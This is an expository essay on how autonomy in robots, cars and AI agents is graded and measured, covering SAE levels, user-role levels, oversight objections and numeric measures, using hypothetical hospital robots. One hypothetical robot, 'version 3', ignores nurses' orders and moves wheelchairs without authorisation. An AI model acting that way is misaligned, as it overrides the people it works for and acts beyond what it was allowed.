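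The levels differ in how much of the dynamic driving task the system performs and who takes over when something goes wrong. At level 0 a person does all of it. At level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed, and at level 2 it does both while the driver watches the road. From level 3 upwards the system does all the driving while it is switched on. A person must be ready to take over at level 3, but at level 4 the system can bring the car to a safe state by itself. Level 3 and 4 systems work only in certain conditions, such as a mapped city centre, whereas a level 5 system can drive wherever and whenever a competent person could.

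A level describes the feature in use, not the whole car, so the same car could be at level 2 on a motorway and level 4 while parking itself. It also describes the roles the designers intended for the person and the system, so someone who ignores the road at level 1 is still the driver. Automatic emergency braking doesn't count as driving automation, because it acts only for a moment.

The 2021 edition of the standard clarified the difference between levels 3 and 4 and added terms for remote support, according to SAE International's *Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'*. The new terms distinguish remote assistance from remote driving, in which a distant person does some or all of the driving. In SAE International's interview *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), the chair of the standard's committee called this one of the more important changes. A driverless taxi can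 receive remote advice on every trip and remain at level 4, because its own system still does the driving. A taxi's level therefore doesn't show how much help it needs, which is the point in dispute between Senator Markey and the taxi companies.

### The user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades software agents by what is left for the user to do. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without the user's involvement. The user is whoever makes the initial request, and can be another AI agent.

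In one example, a user asks an agent to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The agent has the same model and tools at every level, but the user's role changes. At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the research while the agent offers search terms or summarises a document. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*, who divides the work with the agent and can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time. At level 3 the agent does most of the planning and research, and the user is a *consultant*, who gives advice and can ask for changes but may be unable to take over.

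At level 4 the agent turns to the user only when it can't continue or needs permission, for instance if a database requires a password. The user is then an *approver*. At level 5 the agent delivers a finished report, and the user is an *observer*, who can read a log of the agent's activity but can influence the agent only with an emergency off switch.

The agent has the same abilities at every level, so its level is a design decision rather than a result of its capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every step. An agent that can only use a calculator has high autonomy if it works through many sums without supervision.

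### Grading the hospital robots

Version 2 of the hospital robot, unlike version 1, chooses its own deliveries. Suppose that both report their choices on a screen at the ward desk, and that both call a remote worker when they get stuck. They get these grades:

| Scale and what it is grading | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels: choosing a route | 7 | 7 |
| Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels: choosing a delivery | 1 | 7 |
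| Beer, Fisk and Rogers's ten levels: the whole job | 7 or 8 | 7 or 8 |
| The five user roles: the whole job | 4 | 4 |

Version 1 gets two very different grades on the 1978 scale because the nurse chooses the delivery and the robot chooses the route. Their average is 4, the level at which a computer suggests one option and leaves the rest to the person, but Version 1 never works that way. This example shows why Miller and Parasuraman preferred to grade subtasks.

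On the scale by Beer, Fisk and Rogers, each robot fits both level 8, because it works towards a high-level goal that people gave it, and level 7, because it asks for help when it has difficulty. The scale also doesn't separate the two versions, since "take this to the fourth floor" and "keep the wards supplied" can both be high-level goals.

Graded by the user's role, both robots are at level 4 because they involve people only when they can't continue. This treats the hospital as the user. Even if the user were only the nurse who made the request, and the robot needed nothing more from her, it wouldn't be at level 5, because a level 5 agent has to get past obstacles by itself. Version 1 would stay at level 4 even if it went a year without calling for help, as long as its designers had given it a way to call.

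A grade of 4 out of 5 isn't comparable to 7 out of 10, because the first describes a person's role and the second describes how a decision gets made. Only the 1978 scale reflects version 2's extra freedom, and only when someone grades the choice of deliveries, which is easy to overlook. For example, *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, a 2026 interview study, describes delivery robots as taking orders at intervals and working without human oversight in between. This description is accurate but omits who decides what to order.

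### Objections to levels

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, objected that levels focus attention on the computer rather than on how it and its operators work together. A machine may do several things at once with different amounts of help, and the division of work may change between phases of a mission. The board proposed that designers instead consider which people, from a vehicle's operator to a mission commander, need to make which decisions, how this changes during a mission, and what they would gain and lose by giving a decision to the machine.

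*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman, Johnson and Woods, 2013) criticizes levels of autonomy more broadly. It rejects the idea that autonomy has a single dimension, because one number can't represent both self-sufficiency and self-directedness. It also rejects the idea that levels are a sound scientific basis for planning how to develop autonomous systems. A numbered scale makes each step up look like progress, but a hospital gains nothing by moving its robot from level 5 to level 7 if the robot no longer needs approval for detours and the person who gave it was catching its mistakes. The paper also disputes that a fully autonomous machine would no longer need to work with people.

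Kim and colleagues similarly regard Beer's and Huang's scales as one-dimensional measures of human involvement. This slightly oversimplifies Huang's scale, ALFUS, which has three axes, though two of them describe the robot's job and surroundings rather than the robot itself.

An article in the aviation publication eVTOL News rejects grades altogether, arguing that a person or machine doing any given task is either autonomous or supervised. This division fits many small tasks, and an overall grade may only reflect how many of them a machine does alone. It doesn't fit level 6 on the 1978 scale well, because nobody has to approve a decision at that level but somebody has a short time to stop it. The article also holds that autonomy exists only when the user delegates authority, so a robot that acted on its own authority wouldn't be autonomous by this definition.

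Different parts of a large machine may have different levels of autonomy at the same time. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* proposes building autonomy into every part of a spacecraft by adding a decision-making loop around each control loop, such as the one that turns the solar panels whenever their current drops. Such a spacecraft could manage its own power while people on Earth planned all its manoeuvres.

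### Capability and relationship

Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz observe in *Autonomy Reconsidered* that many definitions of autonomy combine a capability (what a robot can do) with a relationship (how far it relies on someone else). They explain that the older scales leave out the capability. Sheridan's levels, for example, specify only the relationship, meaning who may start, stop or interrupt the robot's behaviour.

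Goodrich and colleagues therefore define levels by capability. They start with everything that could happen when a robot runs its program, from every possible starting point and within a time limit. They call this set the robot's *behaviour potential*. The part of it in which the robot reaches its goal is its *success potential*, or *SP*. One robot has a higher level of autonomy (LOA) than another only if it succeeds in every case where the other does, and in at least one more:

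LOA(*R*₁) > LOA(*R*₂) if and only if SP(*R*₁) ⊃ SP(*R*₂)

A separate measure of reliance on others is *fulfilment*, the size of the success potential divided by the size of the behaviour potential. A thermostat with a powerful enough air conditioner always cools the room in time, so its fulfilment is 1 and it never needs help. But its behaviour potential is tiny, because it can only switch the air conditioner on and off.

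One test of the definitions simulated a robot crossing a grid of 17 by 17 squares to the far corner. In the hardest version, the robot moved in an unintended direction 60 per cent of the time. Three strategies were compared over 50 trials, using the same sequence of random numbers for each strategy. One strategy succeeded whenever a second did and in other trials too, so it had a higher level than the second. The third reached the corner only twice, but one of those successes came in a trial where both of the others failed. By the definition, neither of the others therefore had a higher level than the third, even though it failed in 48 of the 50 trials.

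Goodrich and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem counterintuitive. It also makes the definition less useful, because almost any two real robots will each succeed somewhere the other fails. A hospital choosing between two robots would probably care more about how often each one fails.

Under the capability definition, a robot's level of autonomy also rises, surprisingly, when a person helps it navigate, because it then succeeds in more cases. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, giving the person more say would lower the level. By the capability definition, version 1 is more autonomous with its remote worker than without, although it would be less autonomous in the weak sense by any definition that excludes outside intervention. Capability matters, but "autonomy" seems the wrong name for an ability that a robot has only with someone's help.

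The account is more persuasive about teams. A person who is helping a robot has less attention for other work. Goodrich and colleagues suggest that if the robot can do everything alone, full autonomy is best for the team because it frees the person for other work. If it can't, the team may do best when the robot acts first and reports afterwards. A robot that asks before acting might succeed more often, but it would take up more of the person's time. The best level therefore depends on what the robot can do, which supports Bradshaw and colleagues' complaint that a higher level isn't always an improvement.

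### Why regulators and users still want levels

Levels are useful when someone has to make a simple decision. A person buying a car, for example, can use SAE's levels to find out whether she has to watch the road. Truckinginfo's *SAE International Clarifies Levels of Driving Automation in New Chart* describes a chart that uses one colour for the levels that need human supervision and another for those that don't. The article also reports that the US Department of Transportation used the six levels in its policy on automated vehicles. RoboticLab adds that governments can apply different rules to different levels, and that planners sometimes have to forecast how a system will perform.

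Feng and colleagues propose a similar use for software agents. An independent body would issue a developer with an "autonomy certificate" giving the highest level at which an agent may operate with certain tools in a certain setting. The developer would have to renew it if the tools or setting changed. Other developers could use the certificate to predict how the agent would behave alongside theirs. For example, a system of only level 1 agents would do nothing, because each would be waiting for instructions.

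They also give an example of how levels can mislead a regulator. Suppose a safety test measures whether an agent can earn money on its own. A level 5 agent can and a level 4 agent can't, so the level 4 agent looks safer. But if the level 4 agent needs only one click of approval to do the same thing, the two are about equally risky.

The defence works best for driving, where everyone is grading the same task and the important boundary is whether a person has to pay attention. A hospital robot does many tasks, so the Defense Science Board's objections apply more strongly to it. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 paper on robots in medical care, recommends reporting four things instead of a single label: what the robot can sense, plan or do; what the AI can recommend; how far the work can continue without input; and who sets the goals, approves risky actions and remains accountable. This description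 is longer than a number, but a hospital manager could read it in a minute, and it would show the difference between version 1 and version 2.

### Does the top level require a robot to set its own goals?

The scales in common use don't require a robot to choose its own goals. Level 10 on the 1978 scale comes closest. In its original wording, the computer does the whole job if it decides that the job should be done. A robot at that level could turn down a job, as version 2 can, but it wouldn't have to think of one. The shorter wording, in which the computer "decides everything", could include choosing goals, though the levels below it all concern how to choose and carry out an action.

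Under Beer, Fisk and Rogers' definition of autonomy, a robot may pursue a goal that people gave it or one that it created, so their level 10 allows goal-setting without requiring it. ALFUS measures how well a machine achieves goals that its operators assign. Feng and colleagues' level 5 agent still starts from a user's request. It has unusual freedom in carrying out the request because nobody can redirect it, but the developer granted that freedom and can end it with the off switch.

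SAE's standard, the most explicit of the grading schemes, leaves the choice of destination out of the driving task, so even a level 5 car goes where somebody sends it. It also advises against calling such cars "autonomous", partly because the word can mean self-governing, but even the most advanced driving systems follow their programming and obey users' commands.

*Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* describes a sliding scale from a machine's dependence on its design and prior knowledge to independence from them. A machine at the far end would be free of its designer as well as its operator. But the paper describes the usual purpose of machine autonomy as doing work for humans, and it doesn't require the machine to choose that work.

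Version 3 sets its own goals, but if it asked for help when it got stuck, it would reach only level 7 on the scale by Beer, Fisk and Rogers. A robot that carried linen all night without calling for help would rank higher. The three-level scale by Adewumi and colleagues is an exception, because a system reaches its top level only by developing its own objectives.

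## Can autonomy be measured in numbers?

Two hospital robots can both be at level 7 on a ten-level autonomy scale even if one calls for help every hour and the other once a month. Researchers have tried to measure such differences by counting how much outside help a robot needs, calculating its share in decisions, or testing statistically how far its own past determines what it does next.

### Counting calls for help

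Suppose version 1 of the hospital robot, which takes its orders from nurses, makes 1,200 deliveries in a month. Each lasts 10 minutes, including any delays. The robot gets stuck 24 times, and each time a remote worker spends 3 minutes getting it moving again. That is one intervention per 50 deliveries. The worker helps for 24 × 3 = 72 of the 12,000 minutes spent on deliveries, or 0.6 per cent.

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it keeps working acceptably after a person stops paying attention to it. Their example is a robot that drives in a given compass direction and stops at the first tree or rock. Over many trips, its average progress towards the target falls the longer its user ignores it. The neglect time ends when progress drops below a chosen minimum, so a lower minimum gives a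 longer neglect time.

They combine neglect time (*NT*) with interaction effort (*IE*), which is roughly the time a person spends on the robot at each contact:

attention demand = *IE* / (*IE* + *NT*)

fan-out = (*IE* + *NT*) / *IE*

Attention demand is the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, and fan-out is the number of such robots that one person can serve. Version 1 averages 497 minutes alone and 3 minutes of help per call, so it needs a call every 500 minutes on average. Its attention demand is 3/500 = 0.006, and its fan-out is 500/3, or about 167.

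One worker could serve 167 robots only if their calls never overlapped, and she would then be busy for her whole shift. Even with 80 robots, she would be busy 48 per cent of the time, so if calls came at random, about half would arrive while she was helping another robot.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood replace neglect time with activity time, which runs from a person's command until the robot stops making progress or gets a new command. Fan-out is activity time divided by interaction time. An ordinary car moves almost only while its driver is steering, so the two times are nearly equal and one person can drive one car. A factory robot may need a day to set up and then run for months, so its fan-out is very high.

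Olsen and Wood also suggest why one can't simply calculate fan-out from a single robot. A person has to notice which robot needs attention, recall what it was doing, solve its problem and give it a command. The first two steps take longer with more robots, so interaction time rises with the size of the fleet.

### How the counts can mislead

Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen neglect time just by slowing the robot down. If version 1 drove at half speed and got stuck as often per metre, it would work alone for 994 minutes between calls. Its fan-out would rise to about 332, but drugs would take twice as long to reach the wards.

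Human effort can also shift to work the formula doesn't count. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that works alone for long periods but needs instructions written in formal logic, and writing them takes so long that the user gains nothing. They also note that roboticists often spend far more time reprogramming an autonomous robot than the robot spends working. If an engineer spent 40 hours that month improving version 1's software, total human effort would rise from 72 minutes to 2,472, or from 0.6 per cent of the robot's working time to about 21 per cent.

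Neglect time also depends on how much the person trusts the robot. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure it in advance by putting a robot in a random place with a random goal and timing it until it stopped making progress. The results were consistently too high. Videos showed that people using the robots stepped in early when they saw a dead end ahead, and gave the robots short, easy goals because they didn't trust them with longer ones.

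Counts like these are still useful for choosing between two ways of controlling the same robot. Olsen and Goodrich describe an experiment by Crandall in which people did mental arithmetic while driving a robot. They completed many more sums and drove slightly better with the more autonomous of two control schemes. The study had few participants, but the difference was statistically significant. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) use neglect tolerance in this way, to work out how much time a robot leaves its user for other tasks or other robots.

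Comparisons between different robots are less reliable because the task affects the count as much as the robot does. *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* therefore bases the degree of autonomy, for any given set of goals, on how much uncertainty the system can handle and how little outside intervention it needs.

Suppose a driverless car needs help once every 1,000 miles in quiet suburbs and once every 50 miles in a city centre. If its maker does 9,000 miles of testing in the suburbs and 1,000 in the city, the car needs help 29 times, or once every 345 miles. If the maker splits the 10,000 miles equally, the same car needs help 105 times, or once every 95 miles.

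The rules for what to report matter just as much. For years, California required companies that tested self-driving cars with a safety driver to report "disengagements", meaning cases in which the technology failed or the driver had to take over immediately for safety. Such a count would leave out a remote agent who suggests a route to a driverless taxi, because she doesn't take over the driving.

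Waymo's figures for February 2026 show how much two accurate counts of human help could differ. Its staff had never remotely moved a stopped car in service, but its agents might have answered several questions per ride. Waymo had 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. This ratio isn't the fan-out, because idle agents could have served more cars and some of the 3,000 cars were probably parked.

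Intervention counts don't reliably distinguish version 1, which chooses nothing, from version 3, which sets its own goals. If version 3 needs 3 minutes of help in every 10 because its wheelchairs jam, its fan-out is about 3, against 167 for version 1. If version 3 needed help as rarely and as briefly as version 1, their fan-outs would be equal. If the hospital counted only deliveries, version 3 would have no neglect time, because it makes no deliveries.

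Olsen and Goodrich would probably not regard this as a fault. They want robots to be effective servants that do what people want, "not whatever they want whenever they want it".

### Shares in a decision

Another approach is to ask how much of a decision belongs to the robot. Barber and Martin (2002), in *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*, developed this approach for groups of software agents. They say others can intervene by changing an agent's surroundings, influencing its beliefs, or taking part in decisions about its goals and subtasks. They treat freedom from interference in decisions as the main dimension of autonomy, and define an agent's degree of autonomy for a goal as how free the process of deciding how to pursue it is from intervention by any other agent.

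This gives different results from counting calls. If a remote worker tells version 1 that a corridor is closed, the call changes what the robot believes, but the robot still decides what to do. The call adds to the month's total of interventions but doesn't reduce the robot's autonomy by this definition.

One can put a number on autonomy by measuring each agent's share in a decision. In Luck and colleagues' summary of Barber and Martin's work, an agent that decides alone has complete autonomy, and one that only obeys has none. Sharing a decision limits an agent's autonomy in proportion to the number of agents involved. *Framing the Concept of Autonomy in System Design* (Beernaert, Bayrak and colleagues, 2018) describes the measure as an agent's relative decision strength.

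Suppose version 1 and a nurse choose a route together. If they have an equal say, each has a degree of autonomy of 1/2 for that goal. If the nurse's opinion counts three times as much as the robot's, she has 3/4 and the robot has 1/4.

However, the robot's 1/4 share may give it no influence. If the robot and the nurse settle disagreements by a weighted vote, the nurse has three votes to the robot's one and always wins. A share of the votes gives the same share of the influence only under some voting rules, so one also has to know how the group turns opinions into a decision.

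The shares can change while the robot is working. Version 1 might have a degree of 1/2 by day, when a nurse is free to discuss routes, and 1 at night. Martin and Barber (2006) report in *Adaptive decision-making frameworks for dynamic multi-agent organizational change* that a group of agents can perform significantly better if it changes who makes decisions as its situation changes.

A robot also has a separate score for each goal. Barber and Martin give the example of a thermostat, which is autonomous in keeping a room within a range of temperatures but doesn't choose the range. Similarly, Version 1 scores 1 for choosing a route when it plans alone and 0 for choosing a destination. Its overall score is 0.5 if the two goals matter equally, and 0.9 if choosing a route matters nine times as much as choosing a destination. Barber and Martin think people who disagree about whether a thermostat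 is autonomous should argue about these weights.

Sviatoslav Brainov and Henry Hexmoor's relative autonomy depends instead on whom the agent is autonomous from. Luck and colleagues list three of its dimensions: autonomy from the user, from the environment and from a group of other agents. An invented score, the share of a robot's choices that a given group doesn't stop, shows why it helps to measure these separately. Suppose version 2, which chooses its own deliveries, makes 100 choices in a week. Nurses overrule 10 of them and the other robots in the fleet block 30. It scores 0.9 relative to the nurses and 0.7 relative to the fleet. An average of 0.8 would hide that the other robots restrict it more than the nurses do.

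Decision shares can distinguish version 1 from version 3 only if someone scores the decision about what work to do. Version 1 gets 0 for that decision and version 3 gets 1. Both robots get 1 for deciding how to do their work.

Even then, the measure has two gaps. It counts only those who take part in the decision when the robot makes it, so the tidy robot, whose designers gave it fixed motives of hunger and tidiness, would score 1, the same as a robot that could revise its motives. It also leaves out whether a robot has permission to act on its decision, so version 3 scores 1 although nobody authorised it to move the wheelchairs.

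### Does the robot's own past explain what it does?

Measures of self-determination need only a record of what the robot and its surroundings did. By these measures, a robot determines its own behaviour if its past helps predict what it will do next, even for someone who already knows what has happened around it.

Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues proposed such a measure in 2006. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, gives it in this form, here for a single step into the past:

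*A*₁ = *H*(*V*ₜ | *E*ₜ₋₁) − *H*(*V*ₜ | *V*ₜ₋₁, *E*ₜ₋₁)

*V*ₜ is the robot's current state, *V*ₜ₋₁ is its state one step earlier, and *E*ₜ₋₁ is the state of its surroundings at that earlier step. *H* is uncertainty in bits, as earlier for the designer, and the bar means "given". The formula measures what the robot's own past contributes. It takes the uncertainty about the robot's current state for someone who has watched only the surroundings, and subtracts the uncertainty for someone who has also watched the robot.

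According to Ay and colleagues, this works well when the robot can't affect its surroundings. If it controls them completely, subtracting their influence would remove the robot's own doing. They would then leave the surroundings out and use a simpler measure:

*A*\* = *H*(*V*ₜ) − *H*(*V*ₜ | *V*ₜ₋₁)

Most robots are somewhere in between, since they both affect their surroundings and react to them. Ay and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to tell whether an effect comes from the robot or its surroundings.

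A hypothetical robot has two states, waiting and moving, and is beside a light that turns red or green at random each minute. The table gives the scores for four rules the robot might follow, if it spends half its time in each state.

| The robot's rule | Uncertainty given the light | Uncertainty given the light and the robot's last state | *A*₁ | *A*\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move after green, wait after red | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
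| Toss a coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch state every minute | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Switch state after green, stay the same after red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The robot that obeys the light gets 0, as it should. The robot that tosses a coin also gets 0, because its past doesn't help predict the next toss. This measure improves on using the designer's uncertainty alone, which would give a robot a higher score for rolling dice.

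The last robot's behaviour depends on both the light and its own state. It scores the full bit on *A*₁ but zero on *A*\*, because its previous state doesn't help predict its behaviour unless the light is also known. The choice of formula can therefore determine whether a robot appears to have any autonomy.

The robot that switches every minute gets the highest possible score on both measures, although it is only a clock. If the light alternated every minute instead of changing at random, an observer could predict the robot's switches from it, and *A*₁ would fall from 1 to 0 even though the robot had not changed. Albantakis notes that such scores depend on the environment in which the system is observed, so they are not properties of the system itself.

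Ay and colleagues tried their measure on simple automata, a simulated agent moving through space, and gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid of a computer simulation called the Game of Life. In a 2009 research report, Bertschinger describes a close relationship between autonomy and memory in simple systems. This fits the table, where only the two robots that use their last state score above 0.

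### Seth's measure

The neuroscientist Anil Seth developed a similar measure from Granger causality, a statistical method that began in economics. One series of measurements "Granger-causes" a second if adding the first's past to the second's own past improves predictions of the second. In *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, Seth (2010) instead measures how much adding a system's own past improves predictions made from its surroundings.

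Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010), in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance*, set out the calculation. One predicts the system's next state twice with a linear formula, first from the past of its surroundings alone and then from that past together with the system's own. For a single measured quantity, the result is:

G-autonomy = ln(variance of the errors without the system's own past / variance of the errors with it)

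Suppose someone predicts version 1's speed from the traffic in the corridor, and the errors have a variance of 4. Adding the robot's own recent speed to the prediction reduces the variance to 1. The G-autonomy is ln(4/1), or about 1.39. If the robot's recent speed had made no difference, the G-autonomy would have been ln 1 = 0.

In Seth's simulation of predators and prey, adaptation by artificial evolution increased G-autonomy. That agrees with the common idea that better-adapted animals rely less on simple reflexes. But a clock scores even higher on G-autonomy than on the other measure. Its past predicts its next state perfectly, so the prediction errors are zero and the score is infinite.

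The linear formula also misses some kinds of self-determination. It gives 0 to the robot that switches state after a green light, because neither the last state nor the light alone helps an observer predict the robot's next state, and adding the two doesn't combine them in the right way.

Copies cause another problem, which Barrett and colleagues illustrate with duplicated variables. If version 1 had a twin that always did the same thing at the same moment, both robots would score 0, because an observer who knew one robot's past would learn nothing more from the other's. Barrett and colleagues solve this by extending the measure to groups, so the twins can be autonomous together even though neither is autonomous on its own.

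### Clocks, tapes and timetables

*Autonomy in Music-Generating Systems* (Bown and Martin, 2012) discusses a tape player, a case similar to the clock. The tape player does not respond to a musician who plays along with it, and someone who has heard the tape often enough can predict every note from the ones before. Yet nobody would call it an autonomous musician.

One could rule that completely predictable systems aren't autonomous. Bown and Martin also quote a stricter condition from Bertschinger and colleagues, that an adaptive system must be able to pursue different objectives in the same environment. Bown and Martin doubt that this condition would exclude every cheat, since a tape could be enormously long and varied.

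They find changing what one measures more promising. For its operator, a tape player has settings for which tape is in it, whether it is running and how loud it is. The player controls none of these, so a record of the settings would show no autonomy.

The time between measurements matters in the same way. In Bown and Martin's example, a passenger in a driverless car is on the phone while the car speeds up from 0 to 30 kilometres an hour. Measured every second, the car looks autonomous because the call doesn't help predict its speed. Over an afternoon, the passenger tells the car to go to a café, a school and some shops, and these commands predict where it will be.

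This measure gives version 1 and version 3 different scores if one records only where each robot goes next and treats the nurses' orders as part of the surroundings. Version 1 goes to the pharmacy or the laundry as ordered, so an observer who knows the orders can predict its destination with certainty, and *A*₁ is 0. Version 3 ignores the orders and goes to whichever of two corridors it visited less recently, so its last destination predicts the next one, and *A*₁ is 1 bit. If one recorded their movements every second instead, the difference might disappear.

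But suppose the hospital gives version 1 a fixed timetable that alternates between the pharmacy and the laundry. It then scores 1 bit too, even though staff chose every trip. The score shows that nobody is directing the robot at the moment, but not whether somebody chose its destinations beforehand. Finding that out requires looking at how the robot works and where its program came from.

Albantakis discusses measures that examine a system's internal workings more closely. A researcher puts the system into each possible state in turn and records what follows, rather than observing only the states it happens to pass through. Such tests can reveal differences in internal wiring that ordinary behaviour does not. They are practical for the small simulated networks that Albantakis studied, which artificial evolution had produced to solve a navigation task, but a robot run by a large neural network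 has far too many states to test them all. These tests don't exclude clocks either, because a clock would still tick on from its new position after someone moved its hands.

### Independence multiplied by complexity

Beernaert and colleagues avoid giving clocks a high score by making autonomy depend on the complexity of the task as well as on independence:

autonomy = *I* × (1 − e^(−*C*/*λ*))

*I* is independence, the share of interactions in a task that the machine starts. *C* is the complexity of the task, which depends on how many ways there are to do it and how uncertain the conditions are. *λ* is a benchmark that rises as technology improves. If the machine has no choices to make, *C* is 0, so its autonomy is 0 however independently it runs.

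Their worked example is a coffee machine. The user spends 35 seconds fetching and placing the cup and capsule, switching the machine on and choosing a strength. The machine's own interactions add up to 90 seconds. Its independence is therefore 90/125, or 72 per cent. With *C* = 0.5 and *λ* = 1, its autonomy is 0.72 × (1 − e^(−0.5)), or 28.3 per cent. If it could fetch its own cups and capsules, its autonomy would rise to 38.6 per cent. If it also chose a suitable coffee for each user, *C* would rise to 1 and its autonomy to 62.1 per cent.

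These figures look more exact than they are. Beernaert and colleagues chose the complexity values by judgement, and say that the formula needs a more rigorous way to obtain them. Oddly, a machine's autonomy score also falls as technology advances, even if the machine itself doesn't change, because the benchmark *λ* rises. A machine with an independence of 0.5 and a complexity of 2.5 has an autonomy of 46 per cent when *λ* is 1, but only 36 per cent when *λ* is 2.

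The formula also barely separates version 1 from version 3, because an order takes little time even though it determines the robot's goal for the whole trip. Suppose a nurse takes 6 seconds to order a 10-minute delivery from version 1, and the robot starts all other interactions. Its independence is 594/600, or 99 per cent. Version 3 takes no orders, so its independence is 100 per cent. If both tasks have a complexity of 1, version 1 scores 62.6 per cent and version 3 scores 63.2 per cent.

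Beernaert and colleagues allow interactions to be weighted by how critical they are instead of how long they last. If the order counted for half of the total weight, version 1's independence would fall to 50 per cent and its autonomy to 31.6 per cent, half of version 3's. The gap would then depend on someone judging, before the calculation, that choosing the goal matters as much as everything the robot does to reach it.
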